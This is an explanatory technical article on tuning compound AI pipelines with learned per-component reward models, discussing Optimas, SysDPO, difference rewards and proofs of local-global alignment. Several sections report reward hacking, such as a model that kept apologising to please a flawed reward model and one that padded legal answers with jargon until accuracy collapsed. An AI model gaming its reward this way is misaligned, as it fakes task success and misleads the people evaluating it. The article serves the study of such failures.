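# Over-optimisation and reward hacking of learned local rewards in compound AI systems

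## Compound AI systems and the scores used to tune their parts

A compound AI system consists of several components, such as language models, search tools and ordinary programs, that pass outputs to one another to complete one task. Some methods tune each component using its own reward model, a learned model that predicts from the component's output how well the whole system will do. The prediction takes little compute but is usually somewhat wrong, so optimising it heavily can raise the predicted score while the system's real performance stalls or falls. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these tuning methods, also called Optimas, with several safeguards against this failure.

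### A question-answering pipeline

One of the five systems on which Wu and colleagues tested Optimas answers questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset of questions that need facts from more than one passage. A question of this type might ask on what date the director of a certain film was born. The system has to find out who directed the film, and then look that person up. Five components share the work, in this order:

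| Component | Job | What an engineer can tune |
|---|---|---|
| Question rewriter | Rephrases the question | Prompt |
| Information extractor | Picks out what to search for | Prompt |
| Retriever | Fetches passages of text | Number of passages, *k* |
| Hint generator | Draws hints from the passages | Prompt |
| Answer generator | Writes the final answer | Prompt |

The four language-model components all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and differ only in their prompts. Splitting up the task helps even before any tuning. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a single language model answering the questions directly scored 21.58 out of 100, and the untuned pipeline scored 33.80.

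A component's *configuration* is whatever an engineer can change in it: a prompt, a model's weights, a numerical setting (a "hyperparameter"), or the choice of model. In their survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025) sort these into numerical and textual parameters. They also note that much of the literature uses other names for compound AI systems, including multi-agent systems, language model pipelines and language model programs.

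The *global reward* is the score of the whole system's final output. For HotpotQA it is F1, which measures how closely the words of the answer match those of a reference answer. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

Tuning then becomes a maximisation problem. Let $x$ be a question drawn from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, let $\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_K)$ be the configurations of all $K$ components together, and let $f(x; \mathbf{v})$ be what the system outputs. Wu and colleagues look for

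$$\mathbf{v}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{v}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[R(x, f(x; \mathbf{v}))\right],$$

the joint configuration with the highest expected global reward $R$. In practice an engineer estimates the expectation by averaging over a sample of questions.

### Why the whole is hard to tune directly

Engineers train a single neural network by using backpropagation to compute how a small change in each weight would change the final error, then adjusting the weights to reduce that error. This requires the output to change smoothly with each weight. In the HotpotQA pipeline, the components pass text to each other, and the retriever passes on a list of passages. A word or passage is either present or absent and can't change by a small amount, so there is no gradient to compute through it.

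The settings also differ in kind, so a method that adjusts weights cannot rewrite a prompt, and one that rewrites prompts cannot choose the number of passages. Earlier work mostly tuned one kind of setting and left the rest fixed, but the settings depend on one another. The best number of passages presumably depends on how well the hint generator handles a long input, and Wu and colleagues note that even a perfect prompt may not make up for a badly chosen model.

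Tuning the components jointly also takes many pipeline runs. Suppose an engineer writes three candidate prompts for each of the four language-model components and considers four values of *k*. That makes 3⁴ × 4 = 324 joint configurations. Trying each on only 20 questions takes 6,480 runs, each with at least four language-model calls, and the search never tries a prompt beyond the initial three for each component. For comparison, Wu and colleagues used the equivalent of about 2,020 full runs for the whole process of tuning this system. A full run is also not very informative, because a wrong final answer scores zero whether the retriever missed the right passage or the answer generator misread it.

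### A score for each component

A *local reward function* avoids much of this. It is a learned model $r_k(x_k, y_k)$ that takes the input $x_k$ and output $y_k$ of component $k$ and returns a number, which should be higher when the output will lead to a better final answer. An engineer can use it to compare twenty ways of rewriting a question without running the other four components. It also gives some indication of which component is at fault, and it lets the engineer tune each component with whatever method suits it. Its training data come from running the system, but the hope is that a modest number of runs will produce a score that the optimiser can then consult many times.

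Three kinds of optimiser make use of the local rewards in Optimas:

- Prompt search generates several candidate prompts, averages the local reward of the outputs that each one produces, and keeps the best.
- Reinforcement learning on weights lets a model produce outputs and adjusts its weights so that outputs with a high local reward become more probable.
- Search over discrete settings computes the local reward under each candidate value, such as each value of *k* or each available model, and picks among the values with a probability that rises with the reward.

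The HotpotQA pipeline needs only prompt search and the search over *k*. Another of the five systems, which recommends Amazon products, uses reinforcement learning on two small models with trainable weights.

None of these optimisers strictly requires a local reward. *GEPA* (2025) describes a prompt search for systems of several language-model modules, and *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the weights of each module using only the score of the final output. The main reasons to use local rewards are therefore efficiency and convenience, which have to be weighed against the errors a learned score introduces.

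### Proxies, over-optimisation and reward hacking

A *proxy* is a score that people optimise in place of their real objective. Proxies are common in machine learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests, which stand in for working code.

The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is liable to break down when someone starts using it for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

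Despite its name, Goodhart's law is only a tendency. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height correlates only loosely with ability, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best, but a team could do a lot worse than pick tall players. Real damage is more likely when optimisation goes so far that the correlation no longer holds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives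 every output the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly.

*Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving and starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models and found that the true score rose at first and later declined, in a pattern regular enough to fit with a formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the word only for the later stretch, in which more proxy reward strictly means less true reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a simple example. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing an apology. The language model being trained kept apologising, its reward went up, and the training run collapsed.

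*Reward hacking* means raising a reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately induced it. They trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted case citations, legal jargon and words, but did not depend on whether the answer was right. The reward climbed steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500, equivalent to guessing, to 0.072.

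The fall happened because most of the model's responses no longer contained a usable answer. The reward favoured responses longer than the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so responses grew until the limit cut off the answer line, which was supposed to come last. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. The model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, so it had probably not lost much of its legal ability, though 35 answers are too few to be sure. Sahoo and Shenk wrote their reward by hand, and anyone reading the formula could have guessed that it would lead to long-winded responses, but the errors of a learned reward are harder to predict.

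Many researchers, including Aouad and colleagues, use "over-optimisation" and "reward hacking" interchangeably. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists over-optimisation as a synonym or close relative of reward hacking. The distinction is still useful, because over-optimisation describes how the proxy and true scores move over time, while reward hacking describes how an output earns its score. Wahi notes that an exploit can be present from the beginning, or can raise the proxy score while the quality of the work stays the same. Monitoring only for a fall in the true score will miss both cases.

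Reward hacking can also occur without changing a model's weights. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that favours length without properly checking correctness. With this scorer, reinforcement learning makes the model wordier, selection among several outputs keeps the wordy ones, and prompt search finds an instruction to elaborate. Errors in the local rewards can therefore affect all three kinds of optimiser in Optimas.

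### Two gaps

A system tuned with local rewards relies on two proxies, and either can fail. The local reward stands in for the global reward, which in turn stands in for the *intended goal*, meaning what the designers want from the system.

The gap between local and global reward shows up in a small experiment by Wu and colleagues, who varied the number of passages that the HotpotQA retriever fetches and recorded both scores:

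| Passages (*k*) | Local reward | Global reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4247 | 0.3398 |
| 2 | 0.5578 | 0.3493 |
| 3 | 0.5695 | 0.3325 |
| 5 | 0.6124 | 0.3598 |
| 10 | 0.6117 | 0.3645 |
| 15 | 0.5949 | 0.3568 |
| 25 | 0.5123 | 0.3465 |

The local reward is highest at 5 passages and the global reward at 10. Wu and colleagues take the table as evidence that the two agree closely. The rewards do agree closely enough for picking a good value of *k*, since choosing the value with the highest local reward would lose less than half a point of F1 on a scale of 100. They agree less closely at small values of *k*. Going from 2 passages to 3 raises the local reward but lowers the global one, and 3 passages give the lowest global reward of the seven settings but the fourth-highest local reward.

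Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if any policy (way of behaving) scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the averages in the table are accurate, the retriever's local reward is hackable by this standard. This is a strict test that ignores how large the loss is, and the differences in global reward are small enough that noise might explain some of them. But choosing among seven values is also very weak optimisation. A search over prompts or weights can reach far more outputs, so it has many more chances to find one that the local reward overrates.

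The global reward can differ from the intended goal. Suppose the reference answer is "7 March 1950". The reply "She was born on 7 March 1950" is correct, but only three of its seven words are in the reference, so its precision is 3/7, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.60. The reply "7 March 1960" is wrong by ten years, but two of its three words match, so its F1 is 0.67. The wrong answer gets the higher F1 because it is shorter.

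Wu and colleagues found this preference for brevity in one of the local rewards Optimas had learned. The reward favoured short outputs and had helped to select a prompt with an instruction to limit length. They attribute this to the use of F1 as the global reward and reasonably offer it as evidence that local rewards learn something people can interpret. It also shows that a local reward can work as intended and still pass on the global reward's faults to the components. Whether that matters depends on what the designers wanted. A bare date is fine for a quiz, but less useful to a reader who wants to know how the system arrived at it.

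The two gaps call for different checks. Engineers can measure the first by running the whole system on fresh questions and comparing the scores. More of these runs will not reveal the second, because the global reward used to score them is itself at fault. Nor will they reveal a component that has stopped doing its assigned job while the final score holds up. To find either of these last two problems, engineers have to check the outputs against something other than the global reward.

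## How a component's reward is learned from runs of the whole system

HotpotQA provides a reference answer for every question, but no reference search queries or hints. The value of an intermediate output depends on the final answers it leads to. Optimas therefore learns its local rewards from comparisons. It tries two outputs of one component in the same situation and records which one leads to the better final result.

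### Collecting comparisons

Take the hint generator in the HotpotQA pipeline. Wu and colleagues collect a training example for it in four steps:

1. Run the system on a question as far as the hint generator, and record the input that reaches it.
2. Sample two different hints from that input, for example by raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random.
3. Run the rest of the pipeline with each hint. Here that means only the answer generator.
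4. Score both final answers with F1. The hint that led to the higher score becomes $y^+$ and the other becomes $y^-$.

The retriever has no wording to vary, so different values of *k* can supply its two outputs.

Both candidates share the same upstream outputs, so any difference in the final scores comes either from the candidates or from chance in the downstream components. The amount of chance depends on the component's position. Nothing comes after the answer generator, so F1 scores its outputs directly. Four more components run after the question rewriter, and three of them are language models that can respond differently to the same input. The labels also depend on how the downstream components are configured at the time, which is why Optimas must keep updating its local rewards as the system changes.

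If each candidate gets one downstream run, a pair for the question rewriter takes two full runs of the pipeline. A pair for the answer generator takes little more than one, because the two candidates share the first four steps.

### The reward model and its loss

All the local rewards in a system share one language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. It reads a component's input and output as a single text and converts them into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. Each component then has its own "head", a small set of weights that turns the embedding into a score:

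$$r_k(x_k, y_k) = h_k\big(\phi([x_k, y_k])\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the shared model and $h_k$ is the head for component $k$. Sharing saves a lot of memory, since five components need one large model and five small heads instead of five large models. It also means that training on one component's data changes the embeddings that all the other heads use, which could help or hurt them.

Wu and colleagues train the model with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. The training minimises a pairwise log-sigmoid loss:

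$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_k(x_k, y_k^+) - r_k(x_k, y_k^-)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two scores into a probability that $y^+$ is the better output. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the better output scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Pairs that the model scores in the wrong order by a wide margin therefore have the most influence on training.

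The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two hints for a question, so adding 10 to both scores leaves it unchanged. An engineer can use the scores to compare two hints for the same question, but a hint that scores 0.6 on one question isn't necessarily better than a hint that scores 0.4 on another.

The label also leaves out the size of the difference, so a hint that turns a wrong answer into a right one counts as much as a hint that raises F1 from 0.60 to 0.67.

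### Noise in the labels

The label $y^+$ should go to the output with the higher *expected* global reward, averaged over the randomness in the downstream components. Wu and colleagues describe estimating this by running those components repeatedly and averaging the results. Each repeat costs money, though, and with few repeats the labels can easily be wrong.

Suppose the final answer is simply right or wrong. Candidate A leads to a right answer 60% of the time and candidate B 50% of the time, and each gets one run:

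| Result | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A right, B wrong | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | Correct |
| A wrong, B right | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | Incorrect |
| Both right | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | None (tie) |
| Both wrong | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | None (tie) |

Half of the pairs tie and provide no preference. Of the rest, 60% have the correct label, which is not much better than chance. Using ten runs per candidate instead of one would reduce the ties to 16% and raise the share of correct labels among the remaining pairs to about 70%.

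Wu and colleagues report that tuning the Amazon recommendation system took the equivalent of about 310 full runs. The system has three components, so 50 pairs for each component would take 300 runs, even with only one run per candidate. With ten runs per candidate, 310 runs would cover only 5 pairs per component. If the 310 runs include those used to collect the preference data, each candidate probably got one run, or very few.

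A model can still learn from noisy labels. In the example, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so a model that saw enough such comparisons would rank A first. The proof that Optimas's local rewards align with the global reward assumes noise of this sort, in which labels are less reliable the closer the two candidates are. But the model has to learn the pattern from similar outputs on other questions, since it doesn't see the same two hints compared hundreds of times, and it needs more pairs when the labels are noisier.

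### How often the learned rewards rank correctly

Wu and colleagues evaluated the local rewards by *ranking accuracy*, the share of output pairs in which the output with the higher global reward also has the higher local reward. Guessing would score about 50%. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to judge the outputs after showing it ten examples with high global rewards and ten with low ones.

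| System | Task | Learned local rewards | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Writing code | 90.57% | 42.45% |
| Amazon | Recommending products | 84.93% | 51.25% |
| STaRK-Prime | Searching biomedical data | 76.64% | 54.37% |
| HotpotQA | Answering multi-step questions | 72.40% | 50.00% |
| PubMedQA | Answering medical questions | 65.28% | 49.54% |
| Mean | | 77.96% | 49.52% |

The judge did no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety and randomness of intermediate outputs, which make it hard to tell from the text alone which will work. That seems plausible, since a well-written hint is useless if the answer generator misreads it, and this can only be discovered by running the system. The comparison supports learning from runs of the system, but it doesn't prove that prompting can't work, because a newer model, or GPT-4o with more than 20 examples,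 might be a better judge.

The learned rewards contain information about the global reward, though much more for some systems than for others. The highest and lowest figures are the least certain, because the validation sets for BigCodeBench and PubMedQA contain only 25 tasks each.

The 65% accuracy on PubMedQA may understate how good the local reward is. If the validation pairs were labelled from single runs, some of the labels are wrong. In the example of candidates A and B, a perfect local reward would always prefer A but would agree with only 60% of the labels. The PubMedQA reward may therefore be poor, or it may be decent but tested against noisy labels. Running the validation candidates more times would help to settle which. There is less doubt about Amazon and BigCodeBench, because a reward could hardly agree with 85% or 91% of the labels if they were mostly noise.

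Wu and colleagues trained local rewards for HotpotQA on different fractions of the available pairs, with three passes through the data each time, and found that more data improved ranking accuracy only modestly. Accuracy was 65.46% with an eighth of the pairs, 67.22% with a quarter, and about 70.7% with all of them. Larger models did not improve accuracy. A shared model with 1 billion parameters reached 72.58%, compared with 70.04% for one with 3 billion and 71.20% for one with 8 billion.

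Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that engineers can save money by using small models and modest amounts of data. But scaling up alone probably won't remove the remaining errors on HotpotQA. If the errors came mainly from a lack of data or model capacity, an eightfold increase in either should have helped more. Noisy labels are one possible cause. Another is that a component's input and output may not contain enough information to predict how downstream components will use them.

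### What a 22% error rate leaves open

The local rewards rank about 22% of pairs wrongly, averaged over the five systems. Random errors would do little harm, because prompt search averages the local reward over many inputs and they would mostly cancel out. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if a local reward overrates short hints on every question, a prompt that asks for short hints will get a higher average than it should.

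Rare errors can also matter more than their effect on ranking accuracy suggests. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a component's outputs is bad but gets the local reward's highest score, and that the reward ranks all other outputs perfectly. Only about 2% of random pairs include exactly one such output, so the ranking accuracy is 98%. If an optimiser samples 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest local reward, it has a 63% chance of selecting a bad output. With three samples the chance is 3%, so this reward is fairly safe to use with three samples but not with 100.

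Ranking accuracy is also weak evidence of how well a local reward scores outputs that nobody has sampled yet. For example, if the hint generator's sampled hints are all between 20 and 60 words long, and shorter hints work better within this range, a local reward that prefers the shorter hint would rank every pair correctly. But it would also score a two-word hint above all the sampled ones, even though such a hint is probably useless. The hint generator never writes two-word hints, so collecting more pairs from it would not expose the problem, but a new prompt could make it start writing them.

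Some reward errors do little harm, however, and some even speed up learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning that Optimas uses. These methods learn mostly from outputs the model already tends to produce. The paper proves that if the reward is wrong only about outputs that are very improbable at the start, training on it gives almost the same model as training on the true reward. An error can speed up learning when the model already produces a mediocre output often. That output can attract more and more probability and stall progress towards a better one, so wrongly scoring it low can help.

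The guarantee about improbable outputs is strongest for short training runs, because the probability below which errors are harmless shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The proof also concerns a simplified model with a single input and exact gradients. It doesn't carry over to prompt search, where one change of instruction can make a very unlikely output typical.

Shang and colleagues also constructed versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted a language model's performance after reinforcement learning better than plain ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, suggests that the optimiser matters too. Accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model worked for picking the best of several outputs. In reinforcement learning, another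 important factor was whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family. Optimas's Amazon system uses a reward built on Llama to train two Qwen models, which come from a different family. The reward's 85% ranking accuracy is therefore a less complete guide to how well it works than it would be if Optimas used it only to choose among outputs.

### Training on system-level preferences without local rewards

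Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, train a compound system on preferences between complete runs, without learning a separate reward for each component. Their method, SysDPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses where one is preferred. DPO makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other, and measures the change against a frozen "reference" copy of the model. SysDPO does the same with pairs of runs.

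Consider a system in which one model drafts an answer $y$ to a question $x$ and a second model refines the draft into a final answer $z$. The probability of the whole run is a product with one factor for each model:

$$p(y, z \mid x) = p_1(y \mid x)\; p_2(z \mid x, y).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a run $s = (y, z)$, let

$$\rho(s) = \log \frac{p_1(y \mid x)}{\bar{p}_1(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{p_2(z \mid x, y)}{\bar{p}_2(z \mid x, y)},$$

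where the bars mark the reference copies. If $s^w$ is the preferred run and $s^l$ the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \rho(s^w) - \beta \rho(s^l)\big)\right].$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how far a given preference moves the models from their reference copies. The loss has the same form as the one in Optimas, with $\beta\rho$ in place of the learned local reward. Each term of $\rho$ depends on only one model's weights, so gradient descent can adjust both models without passing a gradient through the text between them.

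This version, SysDPO-Direct, needs a record of the drafts as well as the final answers. Most preference datasets contain only final answers, so Wang and colleagues also offer SysDPO-Sampling, which generates a few probable but distinct drafts for each question and adds up the probability of the final answer across those drafts.

SysDPO does not identify which component caused one result to be preferred over another. If the first model wrote a good draft and the second model ruined it, the loss still makes the good draft less probable. Such mistakes should partly average out over many pairs, but Optimas avoids this kind of mistake by comparing two outputs of a single component with everything upstream held equal. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) addresses the same weakness in systems that train on one shared final reward. Like SysDPO, it does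 not learn a local reward, but it gives each model a separate training signal based on that model's marginal contribution to the joint result.

Wang and colleagues prove that SysDPO-Direct can achieve what they call perfect alignment, in which the odds that people prefer one final answer to another match, up to the power $\beta$, the odds that the system produces that answer rather than the other. The proof assumes that every combination of draft and final answer could appear in the training data, that training finds the best possible model, and that the reference copies are equally likely to produce every output. No real language model meets the last condition, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that realistic reference models matter when data are limited.

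Because the preferences concern only final answers, two runs with the same final answer are equally probable at the optimum, whatever their drafts. The first model therefore writes every possible draft with equal probability, and the second model's answer does not depend on the draft. Real training starts from sensible models and stops well short of this optimum, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the first model to keep writing useful drafts.

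The experiments are small, but their results are encouraging. In one test, a language model wrote captions for an image generator, and the system had to produce three images that showed steadily more of some quality, such as brightness. SysDPO-Direct raised the share of sequences in the right order from 32% to 73%. Training only the language model achieved 65%, and training only the image generator achieved 38%. However, the same image-scoring model labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so part of the gain could come from exploiting that model's errors.

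The other main test used two copies of a small language model, one to answer and one to refine the answer. A GPT-4-based judge compared the results with the dataset's preferred responses. The untrained system won 12.8% of comparisons, a system whose two models were trained separately with DPO won 16.6%, and SysDPO-Sampling won 19.8%. The gap between the two trained systems is about six of the 193 test questions. The gap was larger when the judge compared each trained system with the untrained one, with SysDPO-Sampling winning 66.4% of the time and separate training 57.3%.

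Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared the two methods, which suit different systems. SysDPO needs components that have trainable weights and whose output probabilities are known or can be approximated. It could not tune any part of the HotpotQA pipeline, which has no trainable weights.

Doing without a separate reward model may also have a drawback. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an output has become relative to the reference copy. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit ones that use a scoring head, as Optimas does, keeping the data, loss and starting models the same. The implicit rewards relied more on the particular words in a response and were usually less accurate at ranking paraphrased or translated responses. They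 did as well as the explicit rewards or better when the subject changed from general conversation to mathematics or code.

Razin and colleagues also found that a model's implicit reward can rank outputs well even when the model cannot produce good ones. They trained a model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but generated no valid routes. These experiments used single models, so they are only indirect evidence about SysDPO, but they suggest that engineers should judge a system trained with SysDPO by the answers it produces rather than by how well it fits the preference data.

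## What local–global alignment guarantees, and what it does not

Optimas tunes one component at a time, so it relies on higher local rewards leading to better final answers. Wu and colleagues formalise this requirement as *local–global alignment*. They set out to prove that an ideally trained local reward has this property, and that tuning with such rewards ends at a configuration that no change to a single component can improve. The proofs assume conditions that real training doesn't meet, and one proof contains a faulty step. Even when the conclusions hold, the final configuration may be much worse than the best one.

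### The alignment property

Let $\bar{R}(x, y)$ be the expected global reward on question $x$ when component $k$ produces the output $y$ and the downstream configurations stay fixed. The local reward $r_k$ is aligned if, for every question $x$ and every two outputs $y$ and $y'$,

$$r_k(x_k, y) \ge r_k(x_k, y') \;\implies\; \bar{R}(x, y) \ge \bar{R}(x, y').$$

If a local reward is aligned, an output with a higher local reward never has a lower expected global reward on the same question. Two outputs with equal local rewards must also have equal expected global rewards, so a local reward that gives every output the same score is aligned only if all the outputs have the same expected global reward.

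Alignment does not require the converse. If two outputs are equally good for the final answer, an aligned reward can score either one higher. In the extreme case, if the answer generator ignores the hints it receives, every local reward for the hint generator is aligned, including one that scores nonsense above sensible hints.

The abstract of the Optimas paper describes alignment more loosely, as a correlation between local rewards and system performance. The formal property is much stronger because it requires 100% ranking accuracy on all pairs of outputs with different expected global rewards. The learned rewards averaged about 78% on sampled pairs.

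For some systems, no local reward can be aligned. If the question rewriter turns two different questions into the same text, the information extractor receives the same input for both. The extractor's local reward must then rank possible outputs the same way for both questions, even if the best output differs.

### Factored systems and difference rewards

Researchers in multi-agent learning, which studies learning programs ("agents") that act together, worked on the same problem long before language models. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call a system *factored* if a change by any one agent raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the global reward. This is slightly stricter than alignment, because an agent's reward can't favour one of two actions that give the same global reward.

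It is not enough for individual rewards to add up to the global reward, as Wolpert and Tumer show with a road network. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes, each made up of a narrow road and a wide road. A narrow road delays each driver by 10*x* when *x* drivers use it, and a wide road by 50 + *x*. With three drivers on each route, each driver's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83.

The authorities then build a shortcut with a travel time of 10 + *x*, which lets a driver use both narrow roads and neither wide one. When each driver minimises their own travel time, two drivers end up on each of the three possible routes, and every trip takes 92. The new road has made everyone worse off, a result known as Braess' paradox.

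A driver who gives up the shortcut for one of the original routes would pay 93 instead of 92, so no driver has a reason to switch. But the switch would save the other five drivers 29 between them. A *difference reward* makes each driver take this into account:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i).$$

Here $z$ is the list of all the agents' actions and $G$ is the global reward, in this case minus the total cost. The second term is the global reward when a fixed default $c_i$ replaces agent $i$'s action. In the road example, the default is to stay at home:

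| Driver's choice | Own cost | Total cost for all six | Total cost without this driver | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 92 | 552 | 399 | −153 |
| Original route | 93 | 524 | 399 | −125 |

Switching raises the difference reward by 28, which is exactly the fall in total cost. Any change in the agent's action changes the difference reward and the global reward by the same amount, because the second term of the difference reward doesn't depend on what the agent does.

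An engineer usually can't remove a component from a pipeline but can replace its output with a default. For the question rewriter, the default could be the original question. If the final answer scores an F1 of 0.60 with rewriting and 0.45 without, the rewriter's difference reward is 0.15. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* applies this idea to language models by subtracting the joint reward earned with one agent removed.

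Giving every agent the global reward would also make the system factored, but the other agents' actions affect that reward too, so an agent in a large system has difficulty working out the effect of its own. Tumer and Wolpert tested this in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, using a problem where each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group, and the aim is for the devices' errors to cancel out. With 100 agents, those that received the global reward learned slowly. The best results came from a difference reward that subtracts the average global reward over the agent's possible actions. With 1,000 agents, this reward beat a simple greedy search by a factor of about twenty.

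*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves with a simple example that the distribution of rewards may not show which agent affects them. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random. One system uses the first agent's choice as its reward, and the other uses the second agent's. The agents behave identically in both systems and the rewards have the same distribution, but the first agent controls the reward in one system and has no effect on it in the other. Optimas's paired comparisons avoid this ambiguity.

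### What an ideally trained local reward looks like

The first result, Theorem 4.1, concerns the local reward that minimises the training loss exactly. It assumes that labels are noisy in a particular way. When the system compares outputs $y$ and $y'$, the probability that $y$ gets the "better" label is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\bar{R}(x, y) - \bar{R}(x, y')]\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that is larger when labels are more reliable. If $\alpha$ is 5, for example, the better output gets the label 62% of the time when the expected global rewards differ by 0.1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 0.4.

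If $y$ gets the label in a share $p$ of comparisons, the loss is lowest when its local reward exceeds that of $y'$ by $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Under the assumed noise, this is $\alpha$ times the difference in expected global reward. The ideal local reward is therefore

$$r_k(x_k, y) = \alpha\,\bar{R}(x, y) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be any number that depends on the question but not on the output. Such a reward is clearly aligned. It is also, apart from its scale, an average difference reward, because the term $c(x)$ doesn't depend on what the component does.

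Reaching this ideal would require enough comparisons to determine the score of every output the optimiser might try, and a model flexible enough to fit them all. Wu and colleagues do not bound the damage when the local reward is only approximately right.

The form of the noise also affects what the local reward measures. If $\alpha$ varies between questions, perhaps because the downstream components are more erratic on some than on others, the local reward still ranks the outputs for each question correctly. But its scale differs between questions, so some questions count for more than others in an average. Wu and colleagues also allow for perfectly reliable labels by letting $\alpha$ be infinite. The loss then keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow, so it has no minimum. The ranking may be perfect, but the gaps no longer measure how much better one output is than another.

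### From rankings to averages

Prompt search picks the prompt with the highest *average* local reward over a set of questions. Theorem 4.1 also states that maximising the local reward gives the same configuration as maximising the global reward. Wu and colleagues prove this using Lemma B.2, which states that if a new configuration of one component raises the average of an aligned local reward, the average global reward can't fall.

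One step in the proof of the lemma is wrong because a higher *average* local reward doesn't imply a higher local reward on almost every question. In the same way, a class's average mark can rise even if many pupils don't improve. The February 2026 version of the paper still contains this error.

The lemma itself is false for aligned rewards in general. A counterexample needs only the Optimas loss and labels from single right-or-wrong runs, leaving out ties. If output A succeeds with probability $p_A$ and output B with probability $p_B$, the probability that A gets the label, given that there is no tie, is

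$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)}.$$

The loss is then lowest when A's local reward exceeds B's by

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} - \ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}.$$

The ideal local reward is therefore the log-odds of success, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, plus a constant for each question. It is aligned because log-odds always rise with the probability of success, but the rate varies. Going from 98% to 99% adds about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

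Now suppose a new prompt helps on one question and hurts on another. The constants make no difference, since both prompts face the same questions, so the table leaves them out:

| | Success, old prompt | Success, new prompt | Local reward, old prompt | Local reward, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 4.60 |
| Question 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.545 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

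The average local reward rises by 0.10 while the average success rate falls from 70% to 54.5%. Prompt search would choose the worse prompt, even though the local reward correctly ranks every pair of outputs on each question.

The same thing can happen with a single question, because a prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. If every output from one prompt has a 0.75 probability of success, the prompt's local reward is 1.10. If another prompt produces an output with a 0.99 probability of success half the time and one with a 0.10 probability the other half, its average local reward is higher, at 1.20, but its success rate is lower, at 54.5%.

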